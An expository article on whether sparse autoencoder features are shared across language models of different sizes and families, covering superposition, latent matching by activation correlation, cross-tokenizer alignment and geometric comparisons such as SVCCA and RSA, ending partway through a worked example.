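# Shared sparse features across language models of different sizes and families

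## What it means for two models to share features

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It represents each piece as a long list of numbers, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers stand for. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few units chosen from a dictionary of thousands. Many of these units respond to one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. Researchers normally build a dictionary from a single model, and it is an open question how far a dictionary from a different model would contain the same units. If the units recur, what researchers learn from studying one model carries over to others, and they can avoid repeating much of the work for every new model.

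### Activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turn each token into a vector. That vector then passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this path as a residual stream. Each layer reads the current vector through a linear projection, computes something from it, and adds the result back. At any depth, the stream at a given token is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far. Attention layers move information between tokens' streams, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token's vector separately. At the end, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with higher logits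 are more likely to come next.

A model's activations at a given point in this process are the numbers it computes there for a given token. The width of the space is how many of these numbers there are. The residual stream has a width of 512 in Pythia-70m, a small open model made for research, and 3,584 in Google's Gemma-2-9B.

### Why single neurons mix several meanings

A neuron, a single entry in an MLP layer's activations, is an awkward unit to study because it can respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

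The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, usually as a direction in its activation space. A space of *d* dimensions can hold only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. A model can therefore give each feature its own direction, with some overlap. The overlap causes interference, because when one feature is active, others whose directions overlap with it look slightly active too. Sparsity limits this interference. If each feature is absent from most text, two overlapping features are seldom active together, and the network's nonlinear steps can filter out the faint false signals.

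In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. When the features were sparse, it stored more of them at closer angles. Something similar seems to occur in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. We would then expect a neuron to have mixed responses, since many feature directions have some component along it.

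### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to recover the feature directions from the activations alone. Let the activation vector $x$ have $d$ entries and let the dictionary have $n$ units, called latents, with $n$ usually much larger than $d$. Bricken and colleagues concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, went up to 16 million latents for GPT-4. The basic design has an encoder,

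$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big),$$

and a decoder,

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, d_i .$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset from $x$, takes the dot product of the result with each of the $n$ rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$, and adds a bias. The ReLU function then replaces every negative number with zero, which gives one activation $z_i$ for each latent. The decoder multiplies each $z_i$ by its own column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and adds up the results to rebuild the original activation. The column $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, the vector that the latent contributes to this sum when it is active.

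Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the sizes of the latent activations, which favors rebuilding $x$ from few latents. With more latents than dimensions, a vector can be rebuilt in endless ways, and sparsity singles out a few of them. Bricken and colleagues also hold every decoder column to length one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty just by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the columns to match.

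The L1 penalty has a side effect, which is that it pulls all activations towards zero, including the ones that ought to be large. Gao and colleagues dropped it in favour of a fixed limit,

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big),$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) used this rule with $k = 64$ on the residual stream of GPT-4o. TopK has a consequence for anyone comparing dictionaries: a latent can stay at zero on some passage only because 64 others scored higher there, so its activity depends partly on the company it keeps.

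A latent is a product of this training and may not correspond to a feature. Some latents are dead, meaning they never fire. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% were dead when they took no precautions, though only 7% were dead in their largest autoencoder. Other latents cover only part of what a single latent covers in a smaller dictionary. When Bricken and colleagues enlarged a dictionary from 512 latents to 4,096, three latents replaced a single one for base64 text (binary data written as letters and digits). The encoder weights that detect a latent can also differ from the decoder weights that write it. Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between them in a replication that Bricken and colleagues published alongside their own results.

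### Why latent 500 has no counterpart at number 500

If two research groups each train an SAE on a different model, there is no reason for latent 500 in one SAE to have anything in common with latent 500 in the other.

The order of latents is arbitrary, even for two dictionaries trained on the same model. For any permutation matrix $P$, replacing $W_{\text{enc}}$ with $PW_{\text{enc}}$, $b_{\text{enc}}$ with $Pb_{\text{enc}}$, and $W_{\text{dec}}$ with $W_{\text{dec}}P^{\top}$ reorders the latent activations from $z$ to $Pz$. The reconstruction, $W_{\text{dec}}P^{\top}Pz + b_{\text{pre}}$, is unchanged, and so is the sparsity penalty. The training objective is therefore the same for every order, and the random starting weights determine which one results.

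A further obstacle to comparing features between models is that their activation spaces have different axes. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves a model's behaviour unchanged. Two separately trained models can therefore represent the same information along unrelated axes. If one model's activation is $x$ and the other's is $Rx$ for some rotation $R$, an encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ that works on the first will give the wrong latents on the second. The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}R^{\top}$, with the offset rotated as well, recovers the same latents from the second model.

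In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) applied an SAE from one copy of Pythia-70m, without correction, to another copy with a different random seed. The SAE reconstructed the second copy's activations less accurately than a constant guess at their mean. McCann then fitted a single rotation between the two copies on one batch of activations. With this rotation, the explained variance (the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures) rose to within 0.025 of what an SAE achieves on its own model. This is one researcher's result on small models of identical design, and it leaves open whether a rotation would work as well for large or dissimilar models.

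The freedom to rotate has limits. In an MLP layer, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, so the neurons can be reordered but the space cannot be rotated freely. Even in the residual stream, the coordinates are less arbitrary than the theory implies. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attribute this to Adam, a training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. These limits do not make coordinate 17 of one model correspond to coordinate 17 of another.

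Finally, the two models' activation spaces may have different dimensions. Gemma-2-2B has a width of 2,304 and Gemma-2-9B a width of 3,584, so the angle between a decoder direction from one and a decoder direction from the other is undefined. Dictionary sizes can also differ. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares a Llama 3 dictionary of 65,536 latents with a Llama 3.1 dictionary of 32,768, so half the latent indices in the larger dictionary don't exist in the smaller one.

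### Firing, geometry and effect

Showing that two latents match therefore requires evidence other than their positions or raw coordinates. Researchers have used three kinds of evidence, which sometimes conflict.

The most common way to judge whether two models share a feature is to compare when their latents fire. Researchers run the same text through both models, record each latent's activation at every token, and measure whether the activations of a latent in one model rise and fall with those of a latent in the other, usually with a Pearson correlation. This requires no knowledge of either model's axes. However, it can mislead because different features can fire together. In 2020, Olah and colleagues gave an example from vision, in which a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would correlate highly despite being importantly different features.

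Geometry concerns how latents lie relative to one another. Two models might both have latents for "Monday", "Tuesday" and "Paris" that fire on the same words but are arranged differently. In one model, the decoder directions for the two weekdays might be close together and far from the direction for the city, while in the other all three might be equally far apart. Lan and colleagues call latents that fire together correlated features, and call them analogous features only if they also sit in similarly shaped spaces. To test for this, they pair latents by firing, then compare the spaces with measures such as SVCCA and RSA, whose scores stay the same when either space is rotated.

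A latent's effect is what it does to the model's output. Measuring it provides an independent check because an SAE learns only from activations, not from the model's predictions, so its latents could in principle reflect regularities in the text that the model doesn't use. In a one-layer model, researchers can estimate the effect from the weights by multiplying the decoder direction by the later weight matrices. This gives the amount by which the latent raises or lowers each vocabulary token's logit. Bricken and colleagues call these amounts logit weights. In deeper models, other layers intervene, so researchers generally have to switch the latent off or turn it up and see how the predictions change.

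Two latents can fire on the same tokens but affect their models' predictions differently. Suppose model A was trained on American text, where a full stop nearly always follows "Dr", and model B on British text, where the surname follows directly. Each model's dictionary has a latent that fires only on "Dr". On the seven tokens of "I saw Dr Lee and Dr Patel", A's latent has the activations 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 4, 0 and B's has 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 2, 0. A's activations are exactly twice B's, so their correlation is 1. But A's latent raises the logit of the full stop, while B's raises the logits of surnames. The correlation is calculated only from activations, so no amount of similar text would reveal this difference.

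Real pairs of latents are harder to judge. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers on the same data with different random seeds and found a latent for Arabic script in each. Over about 41 million tokens, the two latents' activations correlate at 0.91, but their logit weights correlate at only 0.23. The latents still share their main effect, since both strongly raise the logits of Arabic tokens. The low correlation comes from small weights on the rest of the vocabulary, which resemble noise and which the researchers attribute to interference from superposition.

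Bricken and colleagues' most extreme pair of latents fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citation codes. The pair's firing correlation is 0.98, but its logit-weight correlation is negative, even though both latents strongly promote the same next token, a full stop. When Bricken and colleagues weighted each latent's activations by its effect on the token that actually followed, agreement in effect closely tracked agreement in firing. This is good evidence that firing is a reasonable proxy for effect in one-layer models with the same training data, but much weaker evidence about deep models from different companies.

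### The universality hypothesis

The idea that separate networks learn the same features is older than SAEs. Olah and colleagues wrote what became its standard statement, the last of three deliberately speculative claims: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a group of features together with the weights that connect them. Their evidence came from image models. They had found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, along with units that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse patterns. They called this evidence anecdotal and did not know whether such simple visual features were typical or exceptional. They suggested that if the hypothesis held in its strongest sense, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of features, and that if it was mostly false, researchers would have to focus on the few models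 that matter most to society.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish strong and weak versions of the universality hypothesis. The strong version is that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. The weak version is that models share underlying principles but implement them with features and circuits that are to some extent arbitrary.

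The researchers tested the distinction on a task with a known mathematical structure. Small networks received two elements of a finite group and had to output their product (for example, the sum of two numbers modulo 113). The researchers inferred from the weights that every network used the same method. It represented each element as a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices corresponded to combining the elements, then multiplied the matrices and read off the answer. Each group has a fixed set of basic ways to represent its elements as matrices, called irreducible representations. For addition modulo 113, the ones the networks use are rotations at different frequencies.

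The networks used the same method across seven groups and two architectures, but not always the same representations. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks, differing only in their random seed, on the group of all 120 reorderings of five objects. The networks most often learned two representations, though some learned more. Which ones they learned also varied, and one six-dimensional representation never appeared. Chughtai and colleagues took this as compelling evidence for weak universality and against the strong form. It is hard to tell how much of this carries over to language, because group composition has several exact and roughly interchangeable solutions, while predicting ordinary text may leave less room for arbitrary choice.

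Strong universality implies that almost every real feature a dictionary recovers from one model should have a counterpart in a similarly trained model. Weak universality allows each model to hold only part of a common stock of features. Lan and colleagues propose an intermediate version, in which individual latents may differ between models but the spaces they span have a similar shape. These versions are hard to tell apart because a missing counterpart can also result from an error in the SAE rather than a difference between the models. If half the latents in one dictionary match latents in another, the result fits either the strong or the weak form until someone measures how well two dictionaries trained on the same model agree.

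## Pairing latents that fire on the same text

Researchers need a rule for deciding which latents correspond before they can measure how much of one dictionary recurs in another. Pairing latents that fire on the same text works on hundreds of thousands of latents at once, but the scores depend heavily on the pairing rule, the number of candidates and the baseline.

### From activations to a correlation matrix

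Researchers first run both models on one corpus, take the activations at a chosen layer of each, and pass them through that model's own SAE encoder. This gives two tables, each with a row for every token and a column for every latent. Let $a_{t,i}$ be the activation of latent $i$ from model A on token $t$, and $b_{t,j}$ the activation of latent $j$ from model B on the same token. Over $N$ tokens, the activation correlation of the two latents is

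$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(a_{t,i}-\bar a_i)(b_{t,j}-\bar b_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j},$$

where $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_j$ are the latents' average activations and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ their standard deviations. Dividing by the standard deviations removes any difference in scale, so it doesn't matter if one model's activations are ten times larger than the other's. The values of $\rho_{ij}$ form a matrix with a row for each of A's latents and a column for each of B's. The best match of latent $i$ is the column with the largest value in its row, and its score is

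$$m_i = \max_j \rho_{ij}.$$

Suppose the corpus is the eight tokens of "On Monday the lab closed until Friday morning". Dictionary A has a latent for Monday (A1) and another for Friday (A2). Dictionary B has a single latent for weekdays (B1) and one for "morning" (B2).

| Latent | On | Monday | the | lab | closed | until | Friday | morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
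| A2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A1 has an average activation of 0.75 and B1 of 0.625, while the average of their products is 18/8 = 2.25. The numerator is therefore 2.25 − 0.75 × 0.625 = 1.78. The standard deviations are 1.98 and 1.11, which gives a correlation of 0.81. The same calculation for the other pairs completes the matrix:

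| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.81 | −0.14 |
| A2 | 0.47 | −0.14 |

B1 is the best match for both of A's latents. A2 scores lower than A1 because B1 fires more strongly on Monday than on Friday, and A2 does not fire on Monday.

In a real corpus, most latents do not fire on most tokens. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) includes the tokens where only one of two latents fires, since dropping them would hide real disagreements. It also requires each latent to fire at least ten times. Otherwise, two latents that each fired once, on the same token, would correlate perfectly whatever they represented.

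### Three ways to choose partners

Taking each latent's best match is the simplest and most lenient rule. In the example, the average over A's latents is 0.64, even though both have the same partner. That may be reasonable here, because A splits a feature that B represents with one latent. But the rule would also allow one broad latent to be the partner of many unrelated ones. Because it picks the highest of many correlations, some of which are high by luck, the score tends to rise with the number of candidates. The score also depends on which model the search starts from. Starting from B's latents gives 0.81 and −0.14, an average of only 0.33.

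A stricter rule keeps only pairs in which each latent is the other's best match. Only A1 and B1 qualify in the example, so the average rises to 0.81. The rule removes many doubtful pairs, but it also drops every latent without a mutual partner from the average, which makes the dictionaries look more alike than they are. When Ognev and colleagues compared two dictionaries trained on the same Qwen3 model from different seeds, the median was 0.77 for best matches and 0.87 for mutual ones. A mutual-match score is hard to interpret without the share of latents that have a mutual partner.

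The third option is a one-to-one assignment, which uses each latent at most once and chooses the set of pairs with the highest total correlation. It pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, for an average correlation of 0.33. This prevents one latent from being matched to several, but it counts every difference in how the dictionaries split features as a disagreement. If A had seven weekday latents and B had one, six of A's would get unrelated partners or none. When the dictionaries differ in size, some latents in the larger one must also go unpaired.

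No latent can score higher under a one-to-one assignment than with its best match, so best-match scores are an upper bound on what any such assignment could achieve, as Ognev and colleagues point out. The experiments below all use best matches, so their scores are biased upward and need a baseline for comparison.

### Two one-layer transformers

Bricken and colleagues tested the method under conditions that favour agreement. They used two one-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed, both trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. For each model, they trained a dictionary of 4,096 latents on its MLP activations, using the same settings but activations from different tokens.

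The median latent in the first dictionary had a best match of 0.72 in the second. When the researchers compared the models' neurons in the same way, the median was only 0.46. The latents therefore recur between the models more reliably than the neurons do. Part of the gap may come from the search, since each latent had 4,096 candidate matches and each neuron only 512.

The latents that Bricken and colleagues studied in detail matched better than the median. Their DNA and Hebrew latents each had a correlation of 0.92 with their partners, and their base64 latent had a correlation of 0.85 with its partner. But the researchers had picked these latents because their contexts are easy to define, so they aren't a fair sample. The researchers suggested that other latents may have matched poorly because the dictionaries split the same features differently or because the models learned different features.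 Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations using firing correlations alone.

The mismatch between firing and logit weights in the Arabic pair turned out to be common across the dictionary. The measure of effect that Bricken and colleagues found to track firing was an attribution score for each latent on every token,

$$s_{t,i} = a_{t,i}\, v_{i,x_{t+1}},$$

where $v_{i,x_{t+1}}$ is the latent's logit weight for the token that actually comes next. This gives little weight to a latent's effects on tokens that were never likely to follow, where most of the noise lies.

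In another control, they shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in one transformer and trained a dictionary on the scrambled model. The dictionary still contained many latents for single tokens, such as "span" and "nature", although most of its other latents made little sense. Two dictionaries could therefore share single-token latents simply because both models receive the same tokens, so some matches may be weak evidence of what the models have learned.

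Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that two copies of one small model are the easiest possible test. As evidence that features are shared more broadly, they pointed to similar units in other models, including a German detector that another researcher had found with dictionary learning, and neurons that respond to base64 and hexadecimal text from their earlier work. They compared these units by description and did not measure correlations.

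### Pythia against Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, a state space model. Pythia uses attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens, while Mamba keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it at each token. Mamba has no close equivalent of a transformer's MLP neurons, but researchers can train SAEs on its residual stream. Both models were trained on the Pile, use the same tokenizer and have a residual stream 768 numbers wide.

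The researchers trained a dictionary of 24,576 latents on each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24. They then ran a million tokens of web text through both models and looked for each Pythia latent's best match across all of Mamba's layers. Each of Pythia's roughly 295,000 latents therefore had about 590,000 candidates.

With so many candidates, even unrelated latents will produce some fairly high correlations. To measure this effect, Wang and colleagues replaced the Mamba dictionaries with random ones of the same size and sparsity. From 16 repetitions, they estimated that the average best match would exceed 0.196 less than 1% of the time. With the real dictionaries, the average was 0.681. More than 55% of Pythia's latents had a match above 0.7, and more than a quarter had one above 0.95. Pythia's MLP neurons matched their nearest equivalents in Mamba much less closely, with an average correlation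 of 0.291, against 0.078 for a random baseline.

Two further comparisons help separate the effect of architecture from other causes. A second set of dictionaries for the original Pythia gave an average of 0.806, well short of 1 even though the model was the same. A second Pythia model, trained from a different seed, gave 0.725, which is 0.081 lower. Mamba's average was only 0.044 below that. For more than 60% of Pythia's latents, the best match in Mamba was within 0.05 of the best match in the second Pythia.

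The small drop for Mamba may slightly understate how much it differs from Pythia, because Mamba has twice as many layers, which gave each latent at least twice as many candidate matches as in the second Pythia. When Wang and colleagues instead started from Mamba's latents and searched Pythia, they got 0.74, higher than in the original direction. They attribute this to Mamba having a larger share of layers with simple latents, which are easier to match.

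A latent in a given layer of Pythia usually had its best match at about the same relative depth in Mamba, so latents in layer 6 of 12 tended to match latents in layer 12 of 24. The search did not favour nearby depths, so random matches would not be expected to follow this pattern.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with several changes:

| Setting | Mamba | Second Pythia | Same Pythia, second dictionary |
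|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Sparsity penalty doubled | 0.720 | 0.766 | 0.833 |
| Dictionaries twice as large | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| TopK dictionaries | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| Code from GitHub | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| OpenWebText | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

The order is the same in every row, and Mamba's average is never more than 0.055 below the second Pythia's. The averages vary considerably from row to row, so a figure such as 0.68 means little without the details of the dictionaries and the text. The choice of text also explains a discrepancy between two versions of the paper. The preprint, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), used OpenWebText for its main experiment, so it gave 0.74 as its headline result.

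Architecture had a small effect in the comparison with Mamba, but it may matter more for other models. Wang and colleagues also tested RWKV-169M, which combines features of transformers and recurrent networks. Pythia's latents had an average best match of 0.61 in RWKV, and RWKV's latents averaged only 0.49 in Pythia. Between RWKV and Mamba, the averages were 0.55 in one direction and 0.71 in the other.

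### Why complex latents match less well

Two latents can represent the same thing even when their correlation is low. When Wang and colleagues inspected matched pairs by hand, they found that correlations close to 1 mostly belonged to simple latents, such as those for a single word, digit or punctuation mark. Two such latents have few opportunities to fire on different text. A pair for the phrase "more or less" correlated at 0.83.

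Paired latents that are more abstract can share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it. In one pair, the Pythia latent fired on names of particular kinds of written work, such as hymns, treatises and biographies, while the Mamba latent fired on words related to books, videos and events. Their correlation was 0.355, and most pairs of this kind scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Below about 0.2, the researchers usually couldn't identify a consistent pattern in the Pythia latent's activations, which suggests that many of the worst matches involve latents that are noise from training.

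To test this on more latents, the researchers had GPT-4o rate latents from 1 (a single token) to 4 (a high-level structure or theme), based on the ten passages that activated each latent most strongly. Simpler latents had higher best matches, both in Mamba and in the second Pythia. But GPT-4o's scores explained only 29% of the variation in human experts' scores on the 64 latents that both rated. For a separate rating of whether a latent had one consistent meaning, they explained 17%, over 32 latents. The trend is plausible and agrees with the manual inspection, but these ratings measure it imprecisely.

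Complexity also helps explain why best-match scores fall in Pythia's later layers, where latents tend to be more abstract. The second Pythia is an important control because a complex latent should match less well in any other model. Subtracting a latent's score in the second Pythia from its score in Mamba removes much of that effect. Even with this correction, Wang and colleagues could not confidently identify a latent that belonged to only one architecture.

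A newer study of the same architectures shows what can go wrong without such controls. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, Nagaraj, Joshi and colleagues (2026) matched latents in Mamba-130M with latents in Pythia-70M on ten million tokens of Wikipedia. They recorded only whether each latent fired, not how strongly. They scored pairs by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does. They report that 99.98% of Mamba's latents align strongly with a latent in Pythia.

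That percentage depends on what counts as strong alignment. Nagaraj and colleagues set the threshold at 0.35 after seeing that the best-match scores ran from 0.234 to 0.412. Even the best pair fired together on only 41% of the tokens where either fired. Overlap of this size can arise by chance if latents fire often. Two unrelated latents that were each active on half of all tokens would be expected to score about 0.33, and picking the best of many candidates would raise that further. The researchers acknowledge that they had no random baseline. They also compared dictionaries of very different sizes, with 12,288 latents for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia, which gave each Mamba latent more candidates to match. The result is therefore weak evidence of alignment, and the experiment by Wang and colleagues is still the better source on these two architectures.

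### Matching text across different tokenizers

All of these experiments used models that share a tokenizer, so the hundredth token of a text was the same for each model. Models from different companies usually divide text differently. One might treat "1989" as a single token, while another splits it into "198" and "9". After that point the two sequences are misaligned, and comparing activations position by position would pair unrelated pieces of text.

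Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, solve this by matching the text that the tokens spell out. Their algorithm moves through both sequences together:

1. Skip special tokens and tokens that contain only whitespace.
2. Compare the text of the next token in each sequence. If it is the same, pair the two activations and move on.
3. If it differs, start a window at each token. Extend the window with the shorter text by one token, and repeat until both windows contain the same text.
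4. Pair the activations at the last token of each window and continue from there.

The algorithm first compares "1989" from the first model with "198" from the second. The second string is shorter, so the algorithm adds that model's next token, "9", and both windows now contain "1989". It then pairs the first model's activation at "1989" with the second model's activation at "9". It uses the last token because by then each model has processed the whole matched text, and attention may have gathered the meaning of the earlier tokens there.

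Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the algorithm on 1,000 text samples for each of two pairs of models. It fully aligned 992 samples for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 991 for GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen3-based DeepSeek model. Most failures were chat transcripts with unusual characters, such as emoji or curly quotation marks.

Ognev and colleagues extended the method to any number of models. Their version keeps extending whichever window has the shortest text until all the windows contain the same text. If a third tokenizer split "1989" into four digits, its window would grow to four tokens before the windows matched. They ignore differences in capitalisation and spacing. If a window needs more than 16 tokens, they discard the rest of the current chunk of text and start again with the next.

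Across four models, the extended algorithm fully aligned 11,495 of 11,504 chunks, or 99.92%. Of the four million matches, 93% needed just one token from each model. Seven of the nine failures involved Khmer, Hebrew or Lao text, where some tokenizers break single characters into several pieces. The other two involved 17-digit numbers in article identifiers. Qwen3 and Gemma-3 give every digit its own token, so these numbers exceeded the limit.

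At these rates, the method loses very little text, at least in the mostly English material the researchers used. But it loses some activations because it records only the last token of each window. Bricken and colleagues had found a latent that fires on the first part of a split Arabic character. If another model had a single token for that character, the algorithm would skip the position where the latent fires. Latents for fragments of words could therefore look rarer or harder to match than they are.

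### Four model families

With this alignment, Ognev and colleagues could match separate dictionaries for models from four unrelated families: Qwen3-1.7B from Alibaba, Llama-3.2-1B from Meta, OLMo-2-1B from the Allen Institute for AI, and Gemma-3-1B from Google. They built these dictionaries as a control for their method, which trains one dictionary on all four models. Each separate dictionary had 32,768 latents, used TopK to allow at most 128 to be active, and covered one layer about 85% of the way through its model. The text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English web pages selected for educational value.

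On 100,000 positions not used in training, the median best match was 0.450. The medians for pairs of models ranged from 0.399 to 0.506, so the low figure does not come from one unusual model. On a sample of 300,000 positions, the median was 0.428, and 35% of latents had a best match above 0.5.

As a baseline, the researchers matched the raw dimensions of the models' residual streams and got a median of 0.14. The latents clearly correspond better, but this baseline is fairly easy to beat because residual-stream coordinates have little reason to correspond between models. A random dictionary with the same sparsity, like the one Wang and colleagues used, would better show how much of the 0.45 comes from picking the best of 32,768 candidates.

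As a second measure, Ognev and colleagues listed the 50 positions where each latent in a matched pair fired most strongly and counted how many appeared on both lists. The median was 13.5 of 50, when chance would give practically none, so typical partners share some of their strongest examples but differ on most.

Paired latents may still share a theme. The researchers also sorted positions in the text into ten content categories and found the latents in each model that best detected each category. They then tested how well the partners of these latents in the other models detected the same category. Overall, the partners retained about 97% of the original latents' precision, with category averages from 78% to 104%. The original latents were far from perfect detectors, and the test covered only several hundred of them. But the result is consistent with what Wang and colleagues saw in complex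 latents, where partners can track the same subject without agreeing closely on individual tokens.

The four-family result is much lower than the 0.681 for Pythia and Mamba, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to one cause. Pythia and Mamba were trained on the same text, while each of the four families had its own training data and tokenizer. Wang and colleagues searched every layer of Mamba, which gave each latent 18 times as many candidates. Ognev and colleagues used a single late layer, where latents tend to be more complex. They also used TopK dictionaries, which gave lower scores in the Pythia experiment too. These dictionaries were trained on only 3.9 million distinct positions, repeated up to 64 times, compared with the eight billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used. Limited training data may have made the dictionaries less consistent, but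 it probably isn't the whole explanation, because two Qwen3 dictionaries trained on the same data still matched at 0.77.

None of these experiments matches Pythia directly with Gemma. Wang and colleagues tested Pythia, Ognev and colleagues tested Gemma-3, and no model appears in both studies. Even a shared model would not be enough, because a Pythia latent and a Gemma latent could each correlate at 0.7 with the same latent in a third model and still have zero correlation with each other. An estimate for Pythia and Gemma would require running both models on the same text, with window matching to align their tokens.

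## Comparing the geometry of paired latents

Latents that fire on the same tokens may still be arranged differently in two models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* (2024), Lan, Torr and colleagues tested whether paired latents have the same relations to one another in both models. If the relations match, the models share some of the organisation of their features as well as the features themselves, and researchers might be able to use a single mapping to carry many latents from one model to the other. Lan and colleagues revised the paper until May 2025, changing its title and adding more models.

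### Two measures of shared arrangement

Because separately trained models use different axes, Lan and colleagues chose two measures that rotation does not affect.

Both measures start from $n$ pairs of latents. Let row $i$ of the $n \times d_A$ matrix $X$ be the decoder direction of model A's latent in pair $i$, and let row $i$ of the $n \times d_B$ matrix $Y$ be the decoder direction of its partner in model B. The widths $d_A$ and $d_B$ can differ. Because the rows are matched, both scores depend on the pairing.

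Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, devised singular vector canonical correlation analysis to compare layers of neural networks, mostly image classifiers. In their version, each row is an input and each column a neuron. Lan and colleagues put pairs of latents in place of the inputs. The calculation begins with a singular value decomposition,

$$X = U_X S_X V_X^{\top},$$

which finds the directions along which the rows of $X$ vary most. Keeping only the leading directions gives a smaller matrix $X'$, and the same step turns $Y$ into $Y'$. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) then looks for the weighted sum of the columns of $X'$ and the weighted sum of the columns of $Y'$ that agree best across the $n$ pairs:

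$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,\,v}\ \mathrm{corr}(X'w,\; Y'v).$$

It repeats the search for further sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The SVCCA score is the average of the resulting correlations,

$$\mathrm{SVCCA}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\rho_i,$$

where $k$ is the smaller of the two numbers of directions kept. CCA can stretch and skew a space as well as rotate it, so a score of 1 means only that some linear transformation aligns the directions kept.

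Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, compares distances instead. For each model, it measures how far apart every two latents are,

$$D^X_{ij} = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert_2, \qquad D^Y_{ij} = \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert_2,$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the $i$-th rows of $X$ and $Y$. It then ranks the $n(n-1)/2$ distances in each model from smallest to largest and correlates the two sets of ranks:

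$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{rank}(D^X_{ij}),\ \mathrm{rank}(D^Y_{ij})\big)_{i<j}.$$

RSA here uses Spearman's rank correlation. It is high when latents that are close together in one model have partners that are close together in the other.

### Four features in two rotated spaces

Suppose model A has a two-dimensional activation space and four latents with unit-length decoder directions: Monday at 0°, Tuesday at 20°, Paris at 90° and France at 140°. Model B has the same four latents, all rotated by 90°. Monday's direction is then (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B. Each of the four pairs has a cosine similarity of zero, so comparing raw directions would suggest that the models share nothing.

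However, all six distances match across the two models, so RSA is 1. For example, Monday and Tuesday are 0.35 apart in both models, and Monday and France are 1.88 apart.

| Latents | A | B | B with Tuesday and Paris swapped | B with one axis shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, Tuesday | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.41 | 0.34 |
| Paris, France | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.73 | 0.39 |
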